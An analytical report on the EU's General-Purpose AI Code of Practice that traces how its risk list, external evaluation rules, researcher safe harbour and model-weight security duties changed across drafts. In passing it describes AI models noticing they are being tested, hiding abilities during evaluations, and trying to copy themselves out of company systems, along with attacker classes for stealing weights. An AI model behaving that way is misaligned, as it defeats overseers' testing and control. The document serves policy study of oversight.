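The AI Act's strictest rules for finished products apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and a product containing a very advanced model can fall outside that class. Even for a high-risk system, the maker must handle only risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. A small firm that makes recruitment software cannot retrain the model it bought from a large developer. It can still test the results, add its own checks or switch to another model, so CDT went too far in suggesting that redesign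 would be unlikely to help. Switching achieves little, however, if every leading model has a similar bias.

The firm may not know what to look for, either. The third draft required a model's developer to document its measures for detecting bias in the training data, but not to share that information with companies building on the model.

The other three laws have different limits. The GDPR protects personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a trained model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model developer must do one only if it also runs such a service. The Digital Markets Act regulates designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

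CDT wrongly claimed in its critique that the third draft had left out environmental risks altogether, when they were on the optional list. But its argument against relying on other laws does not depend on that claim, and the chairs did not answer that argument in their short note.

### What the final text restored

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. They replaced the list of "other types of risks for potential consideration" with five types from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must base a list of possible systemic risks on these types.

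Appendix 1.1 also gives examples that companies "will draw upon" when they make the list. The examples include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Additions since the third draft include public mental health and the concentration of power.

Smaller changes elsewhere also help the critics' case. The chairs added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, and recognised that a risk may grow with a model's reach, as CDT had argued in March.

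These changes closely follow the protests, and the lawmakers' intervention is a likely reason for them. But unlike the drafts, the final text has no notes explaining what changed, so the connection is an inference from timing and content.

### How a company would assess discrimination, or drop it

Suppose a company is about to release a model that many makers of recruitment software will use, and that their products screen five million job applications a year, a fifth of them from one ethnic minority. The model wrongly rejects qualified people from that minority slightly more often than others, so one in every hundred minority applicants, or 10,000 people a year, loses a fair chance.

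Measure 2.1 takes the company through three steps:

1. **List the possible risks.** The company lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It must take account of general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's panel of scientists. Discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, and the company knows how its customers will use the model, so it would have difficulty justifying a list without it.
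2. **Analyse each risk.** The company considers where the risk comes from and what kind of risk it is. Appendix 1.2 treats the three conditions in the Act's definition (specificity, significant impact and spread at scale) as essential. Six further characteristics can contribute, such as speed, irreversibility and dependence on the model's reach.
3. **Decide whether it is systemic.** If the company concludes that it is, the company must develop scenarios for discrimination, analyse it in full and determine whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the company can drop it from the rest of the process.

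The company in the example would find it hard to deny that the bias spreads at scale, and 10,000 unfair rejections a year could well be significant. Its best argument for dropping the risk is that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could test an older, much weaker model on the same applications. If that model rejects minority applicants just as unfairly, the company has a reasonable case. The new model's wider reach would weaken that case, but the chairs made reach only a contributing characteristic, so it probably can't replace an essential one.

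The risk would be much harder to drop if the weaker model showed less bias, as in the dialect research. The same would be true if the new model were the first that employers trusted to run the whole selection without a human check, because its advanced capabilities would then allow the harm to happen.

The Model Report must describe how the company identified systemic risks of these types, so the AI Office can question a decision to drop a risk. The chapter also requires companies to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where there is doubt.

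None of this applies to the four specified risks. A signatory must develop scenarios for loss of control even if it is certain its model could not escape control. The final text therefore restored a duty to look for discrimination, but not to assess it in full.

### Why loss of control stayed

Loss of control was the most speculative risk in the first draft, yet it stayed in through every revision. This may be because the chairs cared about it. Several had spent years on AI safety, and they included it before anyone had commented on a draft. But their background doesn't explain why the same nine people moved discrimination off the compulsory list after two drafts. According to the joint letter, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, described biased outputs and child sexual abuse material as "already well established" harms.

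Developer frameworks offer a better clue to how the risks were chosen. The second draft listed "established practice" among its considerations for choosing risks, meaning that some providers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess aspects of the risk. The chairs' explainer on the third draft, quoted in the joint letter, described an approach that "many companies are already using" and cited nine companies' policies. The letter's signatories objected that all but one of those policies failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse in any meaningful way. If existing company practice helped determine the list, companies were less likely to have to assess risks they had never studied.

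OpenAI's original 2023 policy is the closest match, covering cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which are nearly the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its policy in April 2025, but the final Code still included manipulation, so the chairs did not simply follow the company.

Loss of control got onto the list through international declarations and the Act itself. The chairs considered whether a risk was recognised in major international documents, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and reports by the UN and the OECD. Recital 110 of the Act, which summarises such approaches, mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. Each of the six risks in the first draft has a counterpart in that recital, so the chairs had a good legal basis for including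 loss of control, and the same basis for including discrimination.

Loss of control may also have stayed because no company fought it hard, though at least one objected in public. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The company, which hosts openly available models and had been on the reported list for the provider workshops, had commented on the first draft's risks in December. It accepted only cyber offence, among the four compulsory risks, as concrete enough to measure, and wanted the chairs to move the other three to the optional list, at least until the Code's next review.

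Hugging Face's main concern was that companies could not show they had handled a risk properly when scientists had not agreed on how to measure it. Large companies could afford to produce tests that looked relevant, but small developers of open models could not. Hugging Face also complained that much of the evidence for loss of control came from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful. These were serious objections to the state of testing in early 2025, but weaker reasons to drop the risks, because the chairs were also writing for the next generation of models.

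The chairs did not accept the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory reported no similar request from Google or Microsoft about loss of control, although it described only parts of their papers. The largest developers may have objected less to assessing loss of control because they already studied it, whereas compulsory tiers for discrimination would have meant new work and obvious legal risks.

Recital 110 and the chairs' narrow reading of "specific" together best explain the outcome. The recital gave the chairs grounds to list all six risks. Once they insisted that a risk must come from the most advanced capabilities, loss of control easily met the test, since a weak model has little ability to evade its operators, but discrimination did not. The main effect of company pressure may have been to make the chairs apply that test more strictly between December and March.

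### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Critics accused the chairs of putting possible catastrophes ahead of harms that people already suffer. The joint letter contrasts established harms, such as sexual abuse images and biased outputs, with a compulsory list of risks that includes loss of control. Hugging Face, an AI company, made the related argument that companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

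The outcome partly supports the charge. Of the four specified risks, cyberattacks and manipulation were already familiar problems in 2025, while catastrophic CBRN attacks and loss of control were mostly fears about future models. Every risk that moved to the optional list in the third draft had already caused documented harm or was closely linked to fundamental rights. This does not show that the chairs thought present harms unimportant. The groups most worried about catastrophe did not campaign to remove discrimination, and two of them signed the letter against its removal.

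The chairs replied that the safety chapter was only one part of EU law. Courts can already compensate people who suffer illegal discrimination, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe in the same way. Before the AI Act, no EU law required developers to check whether their models might escape control. It makes sense for a chapter about the most advanced models to focus on dangers that only those models pose, provided that other laws cover the rest.

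That condition has become harder to meet since lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Those rules cover recruitment software and were among the chairs' main examples of better protection.

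## Testing by outside experts

A signatory runs most of the tests for these risks itself, and a bad result can stop it from releasing a model. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter therefore requires it to bring in independent external evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on it. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called outside assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. Soder works at interface, a European think tank on technology policy. Providers had asked the chairs to make such assessments optional, but the final text makes them the default, with two exceptions.

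### Four versions of the requirement

| Text | Operative words | Risks covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, Measure 17 | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Not specified | None listed |
| Second draft, Commitment 16 | "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | Only risks that meet one of two conditions | No assessor found |
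| Third draft, Commitment II.11 | "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" | Every systemic risk the company identifies | Similarly safe or safely derived model; no assessor found |
| Final text, Appendix 3.5 | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Every systemic risk the company identifies | Similarly safe or safer model; no evaluator found |

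The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had the broadest wording and the least detail. The chairs did not define "sufficient" testing or an "appropriate" evaluator. They asked participants when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", how deep evaluators' access should go, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such audits.

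The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* narrowed the duty. A company would need outside assessment of a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information, for instance because a test involved national security secrets. A model with new capabilities would normally meet the first condition, so the most advanced releases would still have needed outside assessment. In the draft, the chairs presented the change as a compromise between providers, who found strict mandates onerous, and participants who wanted compulsory testing. Companies could reject the outside assessors' conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their Model Report.

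The third draft expanded the duty again. The chairs replaced the vague test of "sufficient evidence" with strict criteria for similarity. To count as similar, a new model had to score no higher than an existing one on every relevant benchmark and have no additional capabilities. But the chairs dropped the second draft's rule for companies without in-house expertise, so a company with an unremarkable model and no experts would no longer have needed outside help.

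The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also explains two concessions. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025 because participants still thought there were too few evaluators. Some participants also feared for their trade secrets, so a company could turn down any evaluator who would not protect confidential information, even if that left it with no evaluator.

The final text is weaker than the third draft in some respects and stronger in others. Under the third draft, outsiders would have assessed the risk as a whole, which could include judging how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do. Now they only test the model. Google had asked for something like this in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, where it objected to mandatory "third-party risk assessments" and wrote that "independent testing should be preferred". Google didn't explain the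 difference between the two in that paper, and the chairs never explained the change, so Google's influence is plausible at most. The final text also loosened the similarity criteria slightly, but it removed the grace period and raised the suggested length of a public search for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days.

### How the final rule works

A company applies the rule separately to each systemic risk, so it may need outside testers for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

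It first checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three things must be true:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
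- No known difference between the two models, such as a new architecture or weaker safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full assessment. The company must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the company developed it. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

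This exception makes sense for companies that release many small variants of a model. Paying outsiders to test a cheaper, weaker version of last year's product would use up scarce expertise. But the company runs the benchmarks itself, and a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside test. Small gains could also add up, because the text does not clearly prevent a company from using each new model as the reference for the next. Five releases that each gain two points would together gain ten. The AI Office could object by citing the requirement of a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

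If the model is not exempt, the company must search early for evaluators and promptly notify those it finds. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Those who need access to commercial secrets must also agree to keep them confidential. A company that cannot appoint an evaluator may proceed, but must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

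Outside evaluators get access, information, time and other resources under the same provisions as the company's own testing team. The access can include the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it works), its gradients (which show how changes to its parameters would affect the output) and a version with few safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train the model to pass.

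### An invented timetable

Suppose a company is close to finishing a new model. The model scores 61 on quick biology benchmarks, compared with 64 for its predecessor, and nothing else suggests a higher risk, so the company can skip outside testing for biological weapons. But the model scores 58 on hacking benchmarks, compared with 41 for its predecessor, so the company needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks.

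- Weeks 1 to 4: the company keeps a public call open for 20 business days, the Code's own example of an adequate search. Three groups apply. One earns most of its income from the company and so is not independent. Another refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement. The third qualifies.
- Weeks 5 and 6: the two sides agree a contract and set up secure access. The Code gives no figure for this step.
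- Weeks 7 to 10: the evaluators test the model for 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Week 11: the company compares their results with its own and decides whether to release the model.

The Code's 20 business days to search for evaluators and 20 to test the model add up to eight weeks, but they need not delay the release by that long. The company can search for evaluators during training, and only the testing requires a nearly finished model. If the model needed outside tests for all four specified risks, four teams working in parallel could finish in 20 business days, while one team testing for each risk in turn would need 80.

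If nobody had qualified, the company would have had to widen its safety margin or account for the lack of outside testing in another way. In the invented cyberattack test, the protected model counted as 18 break-ins, including the margin, against a limit of 20. If the company added five more because no outsider had checked the result, the model would count as 23 and fail. But the company chooses how much to add, and if it added only two, the model would just pass.

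### Access for researchers after release

A few evaluators with four weeks will miss things, so Measure 3.5 opens released models to more of them. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk;
- that version's chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, if these are available;
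- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests, along with its chains of thought.

Evaluators can use the version with few safeguards to see what an attacker could do after getting past the filters, and the reasoning traces may reveal that a model has detected that it is being tested. A company can provide access through an API, on its premises or on its own hardware, or it can publish the model's parameters. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, which can be stricter for the less protected version. The measure does not apply to a model that is similarly safe or safer for the same risk.

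Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators through legal action or technical means such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

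This part of the Code changed less than the rule on testing before release. The first draft mentioned "assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity", and the chairs reported that few participants objected. In the second draft they called this a "safe harbour" and suggested a 60-day notice period before publication. The third draft, in March, reduced that to 30 days. The final text raised the limit to 30 business days, about six weeks, so evaluators may have to wait longer to publish than under the March draft, but it also gave them access to chains of thought.

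The companies' clearest success was on the kind of access outside experts would get. The second draft called for "non-restrictive access to deployed models". In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft replied that this went far beyond current practice, in which selected assessors work under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). In the third draft, the chairs noted participants' objections to the phrase and clarified that access through an API was enough. This documents the influence of the objectors as a group, though the chairs did not name Microsoft.

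### Where the safe harbour came from

Researchers were discussing a safe harbour for AI testing before the drafting began. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that companies' terms of service discouraged good-faith research, because someone who tried to break a model's safeguards could lose their account or face a lawsuit. They asked companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect such researchers from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect them from account suspensions.

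The link to the Code is strong but indirect. Eight months after that proposal, the chairs asked participants about "research safe harbors". The third draft then called for a "legal and technical safe harbour regime", the same two protections as the proposal. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the proposal, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright. He did not write the safety chapter, but he worked for months alongside the nine people who did.

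The researchers very probably supplied the idea and the phrase, although the drafts do not cite their proposal and similar promises have long been common in software security, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. The evidence that they also supplied the detailed conditions is much weaker, because those conditions resemble ordinary rules for reporting software vulnerabilities.

The Code also protects fewer people than the researchers wanted. They wanted protection for good-faith research in general, including work a company had not invited. Measure 3.5 protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the company has accepted under its own criteria. A student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account may not be covered.

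### What the companies asked for and what they got

In their joint paper of February 2025, the providers reviewed the rules on outside testing in detail, so readers can compare their requests with the final text.

| Request in the joint paper | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional | No; it is the default before release |
| Limit outsiders to API access | Partly; an API is enough after release, but testing before release can require deeper access |
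| Bar evaluators from publishing results themselves | No, but confidentiality agreements can limit what they publish |
| Drop the duty to report disagreements with evaluators | Yes |
| Drop the duty to justify the choice of evaluator in the Model Report | No |

Under the second draft, either of the two conditions was enough to require outside assessment. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the providers asked that the Code only encourage it, and only when both conditions applied. A company with expert staff would then have had no reason to call in outsiders, however dangerous its model's new abilities. In April, Microsoft made nearly the same proposal in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* and added a third condition, that the company could find a qualified assessor.

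Companies still objected after the third draft. In a joint statement published in May 2025 by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, trade groups complained of "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments". The same words had appeared in the model providers' confidential paper three months earlier, which suggests that the two groups were working from shared material. In July CCIA (2025) singled out external evaluations when it called the final safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". The chairs had made concessions on the details but kept the basic duty of external evaluation.

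### Security, delay and the shortage of evaluators

Security was the best reason for limiting access. Each additional person who can see inside an unreleased model could leak it or have their computer hacked. But some questions are hard to answer through an API. For instance, a model may hide an ability during tests, and evaluators are more likely to find it if they can retrain the model or examine its activations. The chairs allowed deeper access "as appropriate" and required security measures for it. People who might obtain access to unreleased parameters can also face background checks. This seems more sensible than a blanket limit, although the company makes the first judgement about what is appropriate.

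As the timetable shows, the objection about delay is weaker if companies start looking for evaluators early. It is serious only if good evaluators are fully booked, which depends on how many there are. If ten companies each released three models a year that needed outside tests for all four specified risks, there would be 120 rounds of testing. A specialised team that spent four weeks on each round could complete about 12 a year, so ten teams would be enough. This is a rough estimate, since tests vary and companies tend to release models at the same time. But it suggests that money and a few years could fix a shortage of evaluators, and that a shortage wouldn't justify dropping the requirement.

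Soder and Oueslati similarly argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty to enter the market. They expected this to lower costs and help small developers that cannot hire their own biologists and security experts. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to support evaluators with grants and competitions. The second and third drafts provided for assessors recognised by the AI Office, but the final text does not mention them.

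Their case for outside testing relied heavily on other industries. EU law requires independent checks on medical devices and some machines, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year. The platforms are a better comparison for AI than boilers are, because the market for platform audits was also young when the requirement began. Boiler inspectors work to long-established standards, which AI testing lacks. There is no agreed way, for example, to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

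Soder and Oueslati were less convincing when they cited Enron and Wirecard as proof that companies cannot be trusted to check themselves. Both companies had outside auditors, who approved false accounts for years. The scandals show that outsiders who depend on a client's fees can fail as badly as insiders, which supports the Code's independence rule more than it supports outside testing itself.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models, which power thousands of products, to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains them. Soder and Oueslati agreed that small firms building on a model need independent information about it, because they have too little bargaining power to demand it from a large developer.

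### Whether the nonprofits' proposal shaped the search rule

On 20 March 2025, Soder and Oueslati recommended that outside assessment be the default, with an exemption only if a company found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. Comments on the third draft were due ten days later, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). That draft's example of a search was a call open for two weeks. In the final text, the example is a call open for 20 business days, or four weeks.

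The match in timing and length makes influence plausible, but the chairs could have chosen four weeks independently. It is an obvious choice if two weeks seem too short, and the chairs also used 20 business days for testing. They did not adopt the rest of the proposal. Soder and Oueslati wanted the failed search to be the only exemption, but the chairs kept the one for similarly safe models and gave four weeks as an example of a search, not as a minimum.

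In 2023 Soder had already co-written a paper on outside scrutiny of advanced models with Markus Anderljung, who later became one of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter. The paper covered access, independence, resources and expertise, all of which appear in the Code's rules for evaluators, so Anderljung knew the arguments well before anyone lobbied him.

### The evaluators' own interest

Some organisations that favour outside testing would also benefit from a rule requiring it. METR is an evaluator, as is Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers. Making outside testing the default gives such groups more work, better access to models and more influence over releases. Soder and Oueslati also mentioned a forecast that the wider market for AI assurance would reach $276 billion a year by 2030. That figure covers far more than tests of a few advanced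 models, but it shows that outside testing had commercial appeal as well as safety benefits.

The interest is not always financial. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access and computing credits. Many supporters of the rule, including interface and The Future Society, work mainly on policy. An interest in the outcome is a reason to be cautious when evaluators judge how many qualified evaluators exist or how much access they need. It doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the companies had a much larger interest.

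The Code deals with part of this problem. It requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the company's control and to have suitable policies on conflicts of interest. But the company still chooses the evaluator and usually pays any fee. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company, even if no single client provides most of its income. Accrediting evaluators, or having the AI Office assign them, would have reduced that pressure.

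### Outside testing in practice

Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office but do not have to publish them in full. Most public evidence of outside testing therefore comes from the evaluators' own reports and from system cards, which companies release with new models. These documents describe real outside testing, but also some of the problems that the Code tries to prevent.

METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the Act's duties began to apply. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning traces, the kind of access evaluators had asked for. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Under the Code, evaluators should keep control over the publication of their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a company can still secure a right of review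 by contract.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Apollo Research received an early version of the model in late January, less than two weeks before the release. The model's output included so many remarks that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its behaviour without substantial further experiments, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. More time might have let Apollo run those experiments, though it was not the only source of evidence about the model, and the Code's guideline of 20 business days allows exceptions. Appendix 3.5 requires a company to have outsiders test its model, but does not expressly require it to wait for their conclusions.

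## Protecting model weights from theft

A company's filters, refusals and access limits work only while it controls every copy of the model. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that the final Code calls parameters, can run the model without filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The company can't recall the stolen copy, so its promise to withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable is of little use.

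Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), an American research nonprofit, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND estimated that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $500 for 100 million. It counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models among the best of their time, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024.

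The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which gives defenders one advantage. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. If the company limits output from the machines that hold the weights to a megabyte per second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

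### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report with these figures, sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
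| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class. RAND describes a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures probably needed to reach it. Each list adds to the one for the level below. The measures include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

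To build the benchmarks, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each. They generally assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents becomes feasible. Bribing an employee, for instance, scored 1 out of 5 for the second class of attacker and 4 for the third, so defences against it start at SL3.

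Fourteen of the 32 people interviewed worked at companies developing advanced AI, so the companies' staff helped shape the levels before the chairs began drafting. RAND also intended the levels to help with developer frameworks, which did not yet contain concrete security plans. But it warned that the benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

### How closely the Code's definition follows RAND

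The final safety chapter requires every signatory to protect its models against "non-state external threats". It defines that term using RAND's description of the third class, with small changes.

| Element | RAND's third class | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| People | "ten individuals who are experienced professionals in information security" | "ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" |
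| Time | "several months" | "several months" |
| Budget | "up to $1 million on the specific operation" | "up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation" |
| Tools | "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure" | "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" |
| Access | "no preexisting access to the organization" | "no pre-existing access to the target organisation" |

The chairs kept the order of the definition's elements and most of its words. They changed the currency without converting the amount and limited the definition to attackers who do not work for a state.

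RAND's third class also includes insiders. The Code defines them separately, but its definition also borrows from RAND. Both texts give "a senior member of the organization's research team" as an example (the Code uses British spelling), and both mention disgruntled employees and industrial espionage. The chairs added accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

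The RAND report's influence on the Code is documented. The Code's wording is too distinctive to match the report by coincidence, two earlier drafts named RAND's levels, and Measure 7.3 of the final text cites the report as an example of relevant guidance. None of this shows that RAND lobbied the chairs, who could have read the report after it was published in 2024.

### From a RAND level to a company's own goal

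The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure and included a question for participants about which security standards should apply. Respondents wanted something more concrete. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave security its own commitment and set SL3 as the target, and the chairs said they expected feedback on that choice.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
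|---|---|---|---|
| Target | RAND's SL3 benchmark | RAND's SL3 goal "or equivalent", as a minimum | A Security Goal that the company defines, covering at least non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Listed measures | Required | Illustrative examples | Required, unless the company uses an alternative that achieves the same objective |
| State-backed attackers | Companies encouraged to aim for SL4 or above | SL4 required if a company reasonably foresees attackers of RAND's fourth class | Covered if the company expects them |
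| What companies protect | Weights and related secrets, such as algorithmic insights | The same, with training data and code named | The model and its physical infrastructure |

The second draft was the most specific. It proposed that companies apply its security measures to every copy of unreleased weights. But it would have held companies to a benchmark that RAND had not designed as a standard, and some of the draft's security measures could have become outdated.

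The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the benchmark with SL3's goal of stopping a certain class of attacker by whatever means work. This gave companies more freedom, but the AI Office would have found it harder to show that a company had skipped a necessary step. The chairs let companies prioritize riskier models, such as the later versions from a training run. They also required companies to address the threat from state-backed attackers, which they had previously only encouraged.

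In the final text, Samwald and colleagues dropped the RAND levels but still required companies to defend against the attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, so the minimum is close to the third draft's. Each company must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it is defending against, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The clearest loss is the explicit requirement to reach SL4.

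The final text is stricter than the third draft about individual measures, because a company that departs from one must explain in its Model Report how its alternative achieves the same objective. For example, the Code requires companies to store encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. A company that uses a separate, tamper-resistant device could argue that it prevents unauthorised access to stored weights equally well. The AI Office can then examine that specific claim rather than a general assurance of good security.

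### What the companies objected to

In their joint paper, the providers asked to remove the measures on stored weights and access to them. This is the clearest company objection on record. They relied on intellectual property law, which may help a company sue a thief it can identify but doesn't stop the theft.

The chairs refused to remove the measures, and each subject has its own part of the final Appendix 4. But in the third draft they turned the detailed requirements into examples, citing feedback about "the prescriptiveness of security measures". They did not say who sent this feedback, but the providers' paper fits the description. The companies therefore probably contributed to the change, though other participants may have made the same complaint.

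The second draft required companies to keep weights on dedicated devices, used only for equally sensitive material. The third draft reduced this to an example, and the final text omits it. The providers plausibly influenced this change, since they had wanted to delete the whole measure that contained the requirement. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes dedicated devices, so the final Code is less strict here than RAND recommended.

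### What Appendix 4 requires

The appendix has five parts:

- **General security:** multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates and rules for portable storage devices.
- **Stored weights:** a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and restricted entry to data centres.
- **Access to weights in use:** permission only for the people and software that need it, which the company checks at least every six months, and limits on output.
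- **Insiders:** background checks, staff training, and "sandboxes" that isolate a model from the systems it could use to escape. Companies must also check training data for signs of tampering.
- **Assurance:** staged attacks on the company's own defences, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a team that responds to alerts.

These measures don't correspond exactly to any one RAND level. The appendix includes two measures that RAND places at SL4: periodic integrity tests for staff and, "as appropriate", confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running. But it has no measure on the security of suppliers, which RAND's benchmark includes from SL1 upwards. RAND's experts gave attackers of the third class a 60–80% chance of making progress towards the weights through a company's equipment or outside software, if the company had only basic defences.

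The appendix does not cover suppliers, but a company must still consider them. The appendix is only the minimum, and the company must implement whatever measures its Security Goal requires. Still, a company that works through the list item by item could easily believe it had done everything required.

Outside checks also became weaker. The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text requires independent reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company makes that judgement first. RAND's benchmark requires external reviews from SL2, one level below the level meant to stop the attackers that the Code targets. Another RAND study, of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, identified verification of compliance as one of four essential elements, along with capable institutions, clear requirements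 and enforcement.

### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The third draft had no such exemption, although it covered only unreleased weights. The chairs did not explain why they added the exemption.

The reasoning is probably that a criminal has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, and the money spent guarding it could instead protect something more dangerous. If public models trailed the best private ones by nine months, a company could expect to stop applying the commitment to a leading model about nine months after its release.

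But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models. A model may be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at biology, where theft could do the most harm. A sensible reading would require the public model to be at least as capable in every area relevant to systemic risk, and the AI Office could confirm that in guidance.

The exemption also depends on other companies' decisions, because releasing a powerful model reduces the security duties for every weaker one. The text does not require the release to be lawful, so if thieves published a leading model's weights, companies with less capable models could use the leak to claim the exemption.

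More seriously, the exemption covers the whole commitment, including protection against sabotage. A better public model makes theft less harmful, but it does not protect the customers of a company whose model an intruder has altered. The exemption should have covered only theft. Article 55 has no similar exception, so a company that left an exempt model unprotected against tampering could still breach the Act.

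### Attackers backed by states

The Code's minimum is reasonable protection against criminal groups and insiders, but too low against a hostile intelligence service. RAND's fourth class of attacker has ten times the people and budget of the third, along with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Some methods are realistic only for states. RAND's experts gave the third class at most a 20% chance of succeeding by getting an agent hired at the target company, compared with 40–60% for the fourth class and more than 80% for the fifth.

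States can also make repeated attempts. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The Security Goal must include "other expected threat actors", and a developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no state wants to steal it. The AI Office can challenge a goal that leaves states out, but the third draft would have given the office a much better basis for a challenge because that draft specified both the attacker and the level of protection.

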